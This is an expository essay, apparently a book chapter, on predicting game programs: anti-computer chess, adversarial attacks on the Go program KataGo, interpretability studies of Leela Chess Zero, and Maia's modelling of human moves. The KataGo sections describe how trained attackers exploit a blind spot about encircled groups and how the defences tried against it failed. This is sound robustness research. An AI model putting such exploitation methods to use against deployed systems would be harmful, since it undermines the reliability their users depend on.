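Searching three half-moves ahead, the program calculates that giving up a pawn saves the bishop. On the next turn the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up another pawn if one is available. An opponent who knows the search depth can predict this.

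Against strong programs, people more often used slow plans. In the Computer History Museum interview, Campbell described the method as exchanging as few pawns as possible, hiding behind a wall of them, and preparing an attack that might take ten, fifteen or twenty moves. In an open position, pieces meet quickly and the program's search reaches the consequences of a mistake, but when the pawns are locked, those consequences may come twenty or thirty half-moves later. The program can still defend itself if its evaluation function detects that an attack is being prepared, so the method works best when the search is too short to reach the attack and the evaluation function also fails to detect it.

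Vladimir Kramnik, who had by then taken the world title from Kasparov, used this approach in an eight-game match against the program Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. He won the second and third games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that were too far ahead for the program's search to find. He also had months before the match to practise against a copy of the program, and its makers had agreed not to change it. Kasparov had no copy of Deep Blue, so he had to rely on what he knew about computers in general.

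Kramnik then blundered and lost the fifth game. In the sixth he gave up a piece for an attack, the kind of fight in which programs defend best. Deep Fritz found the defence and Kramnik resigned, but later analysis showed that he could probably have drawn. The match ended 4–4. Although Kramnik had studied the machine's weaknesses for months, he still gave it too much credit once the position became complicated.

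Predictions based on a machine's limits can also fail if those limits have changed or the machine can get around them. In the last game of the 1997 match, Kasparov allowed a well-known knight sacrifice and lost in 19 moves. He later said he had expected a computer not to give up a knight without a concrete gain. But Deep Blue had a library of opening moves that grandmasters had helped choose, so it did not need to find the sacrifice by search. Schaeffer and Plaat thought at the time that Kasparov had simply played two moves in the wrong order.

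Anti-computer play became less useful as programs searched deeper and programmers made them avoid locked positions. Today's best chess programs beat all human players, even in locked positions.

### Accidents and weaknesses

No opponent could have exploited the bug at move 44 as Kramnik exploited the horizon, because the bug depended on the program's clock-handling and no opponent knew what triggered it. If such an error occurs once in a thousand moves, a predictor who assumes good play is wrong about one move in a thousand and has little to gain by changing method. The horizon causes errors in a recognisable kind of position, which an opponent can bring about on purpose. A weakness that appears in one ordinary game in a thousand may then appear in nearly every game against someone who knows of it, and nobody could tell this from the program's past results.

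An example comes from Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and capture a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Programs had been beating the best human players since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these. Without playing Go well, it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength.

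The attacker let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and meanwhile surrounded the ring from outside. A competent human player would notice the danger, but KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

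Yudkowsky could be confident that Kasparov would win, but here even the predicted winner lost. KataGo's Elo rating was accurate only for opponents who tried to play well. A faster computer would not remove the weakness by searching further ahead, since the attack still won most games when KataGo examined millions of positions per move. KataGo's neural network guides its search, so when the network misjudges the ring as safe, it directs the search away from the lines in which the ring is captured.

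KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this remedy and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The updated KataGo resisted the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat it in 91 per cent of games. The second remedy was to train KataGo against a series of attackers, each of which had learned to beat the previous version, and the last attacker still won 81 per cent of games. The third was to build a program on a different type of neural network, and it lost 78 per cent. Most of the successful new attacks again used rings of stones. By 2024, programmers had blocked particular versions of the trick, but their programs still could not reliably tell when a ring was in danger.

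## Leela Chess Zero: a search process found inside the network, and overruled

The attacks on KataGo revealed a weakness by finding positions in which it lost. With Leela Chess Zero, a freely available chess engine that also uses a neural network to guide its search, researchers have looked inside the network for the causes of a move. They have mostly studied its policy network alone, with search switched off, so that the network chooses a move in a single pass.

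Without that search, the network might only recognise patterns on the board. For example, it could play a knight fork because forks usually work, without computing what happens afterwards. Or it might work out future moves within the single pass. Nobody programmed it to do so, but training might have produced such a process.

### One place for each square

The network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* has 15 layers and roughly 100 million adjustable settings. It keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each layer revises all 64 lists. At the end, the network scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square), then turns the scores into probabilities. A bot using a slightly smaller network of this kind,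 without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that controls how much information flows from one to the other, so each head computes 64 × 64, or 4,096, weights. Because the network's numbers correspond to squares on the board, researchers can check whether information about a rook's move to h4 is stored in the numbers for h4.

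### Patching and probing a puzzle

In one of the puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

Activation patching can test this. The researchers first run the network on the puzzle, then on an altered board where a small change at h6 means the knight move is no longer good. Finally, they run the original puzzle again, but after one chosen layer they replace the list for one square with the list from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move drops sharply, the original list contained information the network needed.

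In the early layers, the drop is largest at h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the middle layers, it is largest at h4, where the rook delivers mate two moves later. In the late layers, it is largest at g6, which the network uses to score the knight move.

The same pattern appeared across about 22,500 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. This averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent only to 37. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever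 of 61 others had the largest effect.

Patching whole attention heads identified one, L12H12, as especially important. It often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which in the example means from h4 to g6. Setting only the attention weight that links those two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together usually had a much smaller effect. It is remarkable that a single weight can have this much effect, since the network has about 1.5 million of them.

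Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's target square only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

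A probe answers a different question, whether someone can read the future move off the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained a small model that is given the first move's target square t and scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the network's lists for the two squares, and training sets the tables of numbers U and V and the constant c. The probe identified the right square in 92 per cent of puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent when applied to a copy of the network with random settings, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses this information, but the patching results are evidence that it does.

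### How the researchers chose the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept one in forty. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10 per cent, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They also required that the opponent's reply be fairly obvious and that Leela give each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50 per cent. They chose the altered boards in a similar way, keeping those where the change affected Leela but hardly affected the smaller network.

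This is a sensible way to find out whether look-ahead exists, but it gives little evidence of how often the network relies on it in ordinary play. The selection also favoured one kind of tactic. In 83 per cent of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The researchers also tested only one line of play at a time, so they claimed to have found look-ahead, but not search in the sense of comparing several lines.

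The requirement that Leela solve every puzzle turned out to matter most. The researchers reasoned that if the network missed the winning move, they had no reason to expect to find the winning line inside it.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by the squares on which successive moves land. Patching the fifth move's target square often affected the first move too. A probe could read the seventh move with only low accuracy, though somewhat better than from a random network. Head L12H12 had a strong effect when the opponent captured on the first move's target square and the third move landed elsewhere, especially if the line ended in mate. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

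Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is some evidence that the network compares alternatives, as a search would.

Cruz could not tell whether the network plans or has learned very elaborate patterns. The difference would matter for prediction, because a general procedure for working out moves should still work in positions unlike those in training, where learned patterns should fail. Tests on puzzles from ordinary games cannot easily distinguish the two, and the network could be doing both.

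### Forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek looked at the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had set aside. To see which move the network favours at each layer, they ran it up to that layer, zeroed everything the later layers would have added, and fed the result to the part that turns activations into move probabilities.

The readings are good enough to play passable chess, even though that part normally receives only the output of the last layer. In a tournament between the layers, numbered from 0 to 14, the move preferences after layer 10 had a rating of 1082, those after layer 13 had 1670, and the complete network had 2268.

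One of the puzzles is a mate in two for Black, who must start by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network plays a quiet queen move to c8 instead.

| Reading taken after | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (the network's answer) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

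Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* when the correct first move ranks top at some layer but not in the final answer. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves were on the board. Forgetting also appeared in four other Leela networks of different sizes.

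A network can rank the right move top at an early layer without having worked out the answer, so calling the move "forgotten" may be misleading. The early layers favour captures of all kinds, and in the example the winning capture is already top after layer 0, too early for much look-ahead. If a network gives fifteen different readings of a position, some will be right by luck.

The researchers therefore repeated the 2024 experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, and probes read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In the example, removing the one weight in L12H12 lowered the winning move's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

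The most direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13. Removing the L12H12 weight cost the correct move first place in 29.9 per cent of them, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights did so in only 9.8 per cent. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the 29.9 per cent to 44.4. These are lower limits, since the information may take other routes. The results show that the network's preference for the correct move depended on look-ahead in many forgotten puzzles, though not in all 8,648.

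Much of the forgetting happens in the final layer. This layer first exchanges information between squares and then processes each square separately. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the first of these steps.

### What kind of move gets lost

In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material balance is at some point worse than at the start. About three-quarters of the correct first moves are checks, and a similar share are captures. In 68.3 per cent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. The filters used to choose the puzzles favour sacrifices, as they did in 2024, which partly explains the 87.3 per cent figure. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles without those filters, which allows a fairer comparison, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared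 with 26 per cent of solved ones.

Leela's network has a second output, the *value head*, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, it estimates better winning chances for the player after the correct move than after the network's top move. These estimates come from separate runs, each on the board after one of the moves, where the win is easier to detect. They therefore don't show that the network identifies the better move and then plays the other.

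The value head does not detect the win in the puzzle's starting position. Its average estimate there is a 21.6 per cent chance of winning for forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0 per cent for solved ones. After the correct move, its estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 per cent. In the f1 example, it rises from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent. Before the move, the value head's output is therefore consistent with the policy head's, and neither reflects what the look-ahead has partly computed.

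### Steering the network away from caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they borrowed scoring terms from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose authors wrote separate formulas for such things as king safety and threats. For a term c, they calculated how much each legal move m would change it, and averaged the changes using the probabilities that a layer gives the moves:

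Δc = Σ P(m) × (c after m − c before m)

Suppose one move improves the king's safety by 20 points and another worsens it by 30. A layer that gives each move a probability of one-half scores −5 for king safety, and a layer that gives the first move 0.9 scores +15. Over 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that attacked the enemy king and made threats. The late layers leaned increasingly towards moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

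This was only a correlation, so the researchers changed the activations directly, using a method called steering. They calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for a given term, and averaged these changes over ordinary positions to get a single direction. They then shifted the activations for all 64 squares along or against that direction and let the network finish its pass.

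The best setting pushed the network, after layer 13, to give less weight to the opponent's threats. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the network newly solved 519 and lost 129 it had solved before, which raised its success rate from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent. The researchers then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set, and the network solved 71.7 per cent of the rest.

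They checked several other explanations:

- Any disturbance might shake the network out of a wrong answer. Fifty random directions did much less than the safety-related ones.
- Trying many settings and reporting the best one exaggerates its success. The researchers chose the setting on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, for 200 random splits. Every split selected a safety-related term, and the success rate was still about 92.3 per cent.
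- The push might simply favour captures and checks, which solve most of these puzzles. Terms that were better at picking out such moves did tend to steer better. But three of the four safety-related terms did clearly better than this would predict. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, did only slightly better.

These checks make it likely that something like caution contributes to the errors. But at the same setting, the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the checks do not show that steering only uncovers answers the network had already found. Puzzles are also designed to reward boldness. Most sacrifices in an ordinary game are bad, so steering against caution could make the network play worse there. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements the preference, and that they ran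 these causal tests on one network.

A newer Leela network offers a little independent support. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke its computation into simpler components that people can often interpret. In one position White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8. Lin and colleagues traced this preference to components that put too much weight on defence. This is only one position, but they reached a similar diagnosis by a different method.

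### Finding a mechanism and predicting a move

Predicting the queen capture on f1 from the 2024 results alone would have been reasonable but wrong. The network can look ahead to the third move, which here is mate. But the existence of this mechanism doesn't show how much its computation counts when other parts of the network favour a different move. Jenner and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, but they studied only solved puzzles, so they could not have discovered the problem.

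The finding about safety is more useful for prediction. By a rough estimate from the published figures, the network forgot about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles. Among the puzzles it either solved or forgot, it therefore missed about 10 per cent of those with a winning sacrifice, more than three times the rate of about 3 per cent for the others. The sacrifice is still the best prediction of the network's move, because the network plays it about nine times out of ten in these puzzles.

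An observer could have discovered this bias by counting missed sacrifices, without looking inside the network. Looking inside made it much less plausible that the network had simply failed to find the moves. It also led to a correct prediction that countering the network's caution would let it solve puzzles it had missed, even ones that weren't used to choose the intervention.

The study examined activations but ended with a statement about what the network prefers. Dennett could take this as support for his view, since the researchers summarized millions of numbers most usefully in the words people use for a timid player. Changing the preference they described also changes the network's moves, a test that the designer's remark about the early queen mostly failed.

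But "preference" means less here than it does in an intentional explanation. It is an average over move probabilities, and the safety terms come from another program's formulas, which the researchers chose because people can understand them. A player who wanted safety would choose the safest move. In the f1 puzzle, that is the queen capture that starts the mate in two, because every other move leaves Black losing. If safety were the network's goal, we would expect it to capture the queen, but it plays a different move. The finding fits better with a learned rule of thumb that quiet moves are usually better than sacrifices, which the network misapplies here. That explanation is closer to the design stance, although nobody designed the rule.

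One can repair the intentional description by saying that the network avoids the sacrifice because it falsely believes the sacrifice does not win. The value head's low estimate at the puzzle supports this. But the probes and patching show that the network has information about the winning line and that this information raises the probability of the winning move. Fodor required a belief to be an explicit representation that helps cause behaviour, and the information about the third move comes close to that. Because the evidence conflicts, neither attributing nor denying the belief that the sacrifice wins summarises it well. It is clearer to say that the look-ahead supports the sacrifice, the last layer favours a quiet move, and the network usually plays the quiet move in forgotten puzzles.

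The words about safety were therefore useful, because the researchers used them to decide which way to push. But they don't show that the network aims for safety.

### Switching the search back on

In normal use, Leela's network does not choose the move by itself. The engine builds a tree of possible continuations and repeatedly decides which one to examine next. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

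Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c sets how much to explore. The engine finally plays the move it has tried most often.

An example with invented numbers shows how the network's last layer can make the search slower to try a winning sacrifice. Let c be 1.7. A quiet move has P = 0.5 and always leads to an even position, so its Q is 0. The sacrifice is untried, and the engine gives it a provisional Q of −0.2. If the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.26, the search tries it after two visits to the quiet move. If the last layer has cut that probability to 0.06, the search tries it only after sixteen. The value head then rates the resulting position much higher, Q rises, and the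 search keeps returning to the sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues measured this on the forgotten puzzles by varying how many positions the engine could examine. They also built a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13, before the last layer could change them.

| Positions examined | Solved, normal network | Solved, probabilities from layer 13 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
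| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer does improve play without search. Of the 23,601 puzzles that the complete network solves without search, the layer-13 version solves only 76.7 per cent, though it catches up almost entirely after examining eight positions. The complete network is also much stronger in ordinary games without search.

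The network learned by imitating the results of searches, but its caution does not seem to come from them. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, its most visited move was the correct one in 99.4 per cent of them. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. Its caution is probably a habit that worked in the positions it did see.

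For someone predicting Leela's moves, the amount of search can matter more than the details of the network. With search off, Leela misses the winning move in every forgotten puzzle. When it can examine 800 positions, it finds the move in nearly 98 per cent of them, and the network's bias toward cautious moves mostly affects how long that takes.

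## Maia: predicting chess moves without giving reasons

Leela's training rewarded strong play. The Maia programs are similar neural networks, but their training rewards predicting the move that a person of a given rating will play, good or bad. They let researchers measure how often a predictor who assumes good play correctly predicts a person's move, and how much better a predictor can do without that assumption.

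McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced the first version of Maia in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They trained nine networks, each on games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 to 1999. None of the networks used search, and each predicted moves best for players rated near its own band.

### Counting matched moves

Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the predicted move is the one played. The current version, Maia-3, reaches about 57 per cent. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Chessformer*. They trained it on blitz games, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game, played on Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. Most players there have middling ratings, so the researchers resampled the games to give every level equal weight. The network receives the current position, the seven before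 it and both players' ratings. Its prediction is the move to which it gives the highest probability.

The makers of Allie, a rival program, had collected the test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022. They left out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and everything after the first time a player had less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are more erratic. Maia-3 correctly predicted the player's move in 57.1 per cent of these positions. Allie reached 55.9 per cent using search, Maia-2 52.0 and the original Maia networks 51.6.

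These filters raise Maia's score somewhat. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested Maia-3 on games from May 2026, too recent to be in its training data. It scored 57.5 per cent with filters like the original ones, and 55.5 per cent when they added opening moves, moves made in time trouble, and bullet games, which give each player about a minute.

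Monroe and colleagues report a loss for a small version of Maia-3 that converts to an average surprise of about 2 bits. Guessing at random among 32 legal moves would give 5 bits.

### Assuming the best move

A strong engine's choices show how well a predictor would do if it assumed that people always play the best move. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of several programs with the moves people made in rapid games, which give each player roughly ten minutes. The table shows the percentage of moves each program matched.

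| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 3 | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela | Maia-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1600 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 51.7 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 54.2 |
| Above 2000 | 40.7 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 38.4 | 40.4 | 44.0 | 53.3 |

In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) report similar results for blitz games. A strong Leela network without search predicted 41.3 per cent of human moves, compared with 52.3 per cent for Maia-2 and 56.4 per cent for Allie.

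The program that looked only three half-moves ahead was easy to predict for anyone who knew its limit. Weak human players also overlook things a few moves away, but their mistakes are evidently not the ones they would make if they calculated perfectly up to a short limit. Stockfish at depth 3 matched the weakest group's moves no better than it did at depth 15. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had already found in 2020, using 15 depths, that the strongest version best predicted the moves of players of almost every rating.

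The gap of about 13 points between Stockfish at depth 15 and Maia-2 measures how much regularity there is in human choices beyond good play. Much of it is probably error, since the gap is 15 points for the weakest group and only 9 for the strongest. These must be errors that many people make in similar positions, because no amount of training would help a network predict a random slip. We would expect such errors from Stich's argument about systematic mistakes. The gap also includes harmless habits, because when several moves are equally good, Maia-2 can learn which one people prefer, while Stockfish chooses without regard to human preferences.

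The comparison is also unfair to the intentional stance, because an experienced coach would not assume that a player rated 1200 knows what Stockfish knows. Stockfish's score shows how well one can predict moves by assuming nearly perfect play. A coach who assumes the player knows less might do considerably better.

### Earlier moves and the clock

Two players with the same rating who face the same position may have reached it in different ways and have different amounts of time left. In *Otter*, Tarun Kumar S (2026) measured how much this information helps to predict their moves, using a program trained on 117 million rapid games. The test used 1.1 million positions, divided equally among 11 rating bands.

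| What the program receives | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Position and ratings | 47.6% |
| The same, plus the last 20 moves | 52.9% |
| The same, plus the time format and the clock | 55.2% |

Both gains appear in every band, but the first is probably too large to be typical. The version without earlier moves is a weak baseline, since Maia-2 also receives no earlier moves and scored 53.3 per cent, though on different positions. Otter's test also includes openings, where earlier moves help most. In a more direct test, Monroe and colleagues found that a small version of Maia-3 improved from 54.0 to 55.4 per cent when it received the seven previous positions, and that increasing this to 31 positions brought no further improvement.

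Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves help prediction because they reveal what sort of player it is, rather than the player's plan. This explanation is simpler, and it fits the results better, since the gain was largest at low ratings, where plans are probably least consistent.

Dziwniel and Lu tested the effect of clock information by training two nearly identical networks, one of which received no information about time. Clock information added only 0.7 points overall but 2.5 when players had less than a twentieth of their time left. The researchers then took 183,426 positions in which players were short of time and changed only the network's inputs for the clock and the pace of recent moves. In the most hurried positions, people had blundered 11.6 per cent of the time. In those same positions, moves drawn from the network's probabilities were blunders 11.4 per cent of the time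 with the true clock and 9.0 per cent when the inputs indicated plenty of time.

This comes close to giving a reason. A coach could tell a pupil that some of those blunders came from hurry rather than from difficult positions. But the researchers changed the clock time given to the network, not the time the players had. If careless players run short of time more often, part of what the network learned about low clocks may reflect carelessness rather than time pressure.

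### Why nobody scores 100 per cent

The same player may choose differently on meeting the same position again. Suppose that people of a certain rating play move A in a position 60 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. Someone who knows these figures exactly can do no better than name A every time and be right in 60 per cent of cases. For a whole test set,

highest possible accuracy = average over positions of p_max

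where p_max is the probability of the most popular move, given everything the predictor knows. The ceiling therefore depends on the information available. If A is popular with players who have plenty of time and B with those who don't, a predictor who can see the clock has a higher ceiling.

Otter's accuracy rises from 49.5 per cent for players below 1100 to 57.4 for those in the 1900s, then falls to 56.8 above 2000. Monroe and colleagues think that accuracy for weak and average players levels off at around 50 per cent because their play is simple but inconsistent. Larger networks improved accuracy little for these players and much more for strong ones, whose moves are more consistent but take more skill to predict. This is good evidence that the larger networks were close to the highest accuracy possible for weaker players, at least with the information they were given.

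A model that always predicts the most likely move can hardly ever predict a blunder, even if its probabilities are perfect. If a player has a one-in-nine chance of making a particular mistake, some other move is almost always more likely. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter underpredicts blunders for this reason. Dziwniel and Lu got the right rate of blunders by drawing moves at random according to the network's probabilities instead of always taking the top one.

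### What accuracy misses about style

Drawing moves at random in this way lowers accuracy. In the example with moves A, B and C, a program that always plays A matches the human move 60 per cent of the time. One that plays the three moves in the same proportions as people do matches only 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 44.5 per cent, although it imitates people better.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) looked for a measure that would give better scores to better imitations. The researchers adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. To compare styles, they turned each move, represented by the board before and after it, into a point on a two-dimensional map. They then divided the map into 225 cells and compared how often the player's moves and the program's moves fell into each cell.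 A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

| Program | Accuracy | Distance from the player's style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Search made the program much worse at predicting moves but brought its style closer to the player's by this measure. The measure picks up something personal, since two samples of the same player's games were never more than 0.069 apart, while samples from different players were always at least 0.101 apart. But the best imitation was, on average, about as far from the player it imitated as the two most similar players were from each other. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may only spread moves more evenly over the map. The program also missed nearly three moves in four, so it isn't clear that it captured how Kasparov played.

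Researchers have had more success with ordinary players. An earlier method needed about 5,000 of a player's games to predict that player better than a general model did. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needed only 20. They first trained Maia-2 on a varied group of people who had played many games, then adjusted from the one most similar to the new player. Accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent.

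### Players unlike those in the training games

Maia-2 matched 45 per cent of the great players' moves, well below its 54 per cent for strong players online. Siu and Istead also tested it on recent games played over a real board, where it matched 49.6 per cent of moves, only two points more than a Leela network built to find the best move. On online games in the same format, Maia-2's lead was five points. Siu and Istead's own program adapts a Leela network to a written description of the player. Its training games included nobody rated below 600, and when they asked for ratings far below its training range, its moves regained some strength.

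Maia-3 has a similar problem at the highest ratings, because its training grouped all games rated above 2600 together. In *Matilda* (2026), Carlson describes a middlegame position in which raising the players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of the network's top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a change based on hardly any games.

As a remedy, Carlson had Stockfish analyse the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, and trained a small network to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by people rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. To check that the engine's analysis caused the improvement, Carlson also trained two versions that differed only in whether they received it. The analysis reduced average surprise, a measure of how unlikely the model had rated the played move, by 2.3 per cent for players in the 2800s and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000.

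The benefit was greatest where the move Maia-3 ranked first was a mistake that lost at least a pawn. Players above 2800 avoided that move 69 per cent of the time, so an observer who assumed that such a strong player would see the danger would usually have been right to reject the network's prediction. Carlson found the same in Go, where adding search improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs.

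So assuming good play still adds information about the best players' moves, even for a network trained on an enormous number of human games. But it is far from enough to determine the move, since players rated above 2800 chose Stockfish's first choice in 24,203 of 49,332 decisions, or 49 per cent.

### A prediction without a reason

For most players, then, Maia-3 predicts moves better than a predictor who assumes they will play the best move, even without being given the assumption that players are trying to win. Its output is a list of probabilities. A probability of 0.7 for a knight move doesn't show what the player has seen, missed or hoped for. The probabilities are enough for a sparring partner that makes human mistakes, but a coach also needs to know what the pupil misunderstood.

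This could mean that the network has replaced the intentional account, or that it has learned one that nobody has yet extracted. Some evidence supports the second view. Monroe and colleagues used another model to break part of Maia-3's computation into simpler features, and could interpret most of those they examined. One feature responds to an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, and another to a square from which the player's own knight could give check. Maia-3 also estimates who will win.

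But pins and checks are facts about the board, and a network can connect them with the moves people usually play next without representing what the player wants or has noticed. An intentional account would also imply that stronger players are more likely to find the right move. The 2024 study of Maia-2 tested this on a random sample of positions. The probability of the right move rose with every step up in rating in only 27 per cent of positions for Maia-2, and in 1 per cent for the original Maia networks. The test is strict, since one tiny dip counts as a failure, but the result suggests that the earlier networks, at least, learned more about what players at each level do than about what skill is.

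The difference between the two views would be clearer if the players' goal changed. In losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. Anyone who hears this rule can predict at once that players will try to give their queens away. Maia-3 has no input for the players' aim, and that aim was the same in all its training games, so it would presumably go on predicting that people protect their queens. The aim of winning may still be represented in its parameters in some form. But unless researchers can find the part of the network that represents this aim and reverse it, they would have to retrain Maia-3 to make it predict losing chess.

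## AlphaZero's chess ideas and what people can learn from them

A person may learn nothing from predictions, even ones as accurate as Maia's. A player who has just lost to a program wants an idea to use next time, and an operator who supervises a machine wants to know when to overrule it. An explanation is useful to them if they can follow it and then do something they couldn't do before, such as find a better move or see a failure coming.

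### Too much calculation or too much storage

The British AI researcher Donald Michie worried that computers would hold knowledge in forms that people cannot use. One of his examples was a program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in Toronto in 1977. It played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The machine had worked backwards through all of the roughly four million possible positions and stored the best move for each in a table (Michie, 1985, *Human Window on the World*).

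The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every position, and masters usually manage it against people. Two strong players, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to do so against Thompson's table. They knew the program's goal and could see the whole board, but the intentional stance did not help them predict its moves because they couldn't work out the best defence themselves.

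Berliner and Day then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson had no answer. The table contained a move for every position but no general ideas such as "White must drive the king to the edge". Van Emden and Vellino quote Michie in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* as saying that the program lacked a *conceptual interface*.

Michie's *human window* is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. It lies between two extremes. A program that knows only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end is easy to understand, but nobody can do its calculations in their head. At the other extreme is Thompson's table, which anyone could print and use to look up moves, though its entries don't show why a move is good.

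Dividing a task into smaller goals is one way into the window. Suppose, for illustration, that a win takes 12 half-moves and each position allows 10 continuations. A full search covers 10¹² lines. If an expert can name two intermediate goals, such as driving the king to the edge, the program can search three stages of four half-moves each, for a total of 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 lines. A person can also remember the goals and use them in the next game.

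A steel mill gave Michie a practical reason to care about this. In the 1970s the Dutch steelmaker Hoogovens put a computer in charge of the rollers that turn hot slabs into thin sheet, and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could not understand what the line did under computer control. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was working well, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

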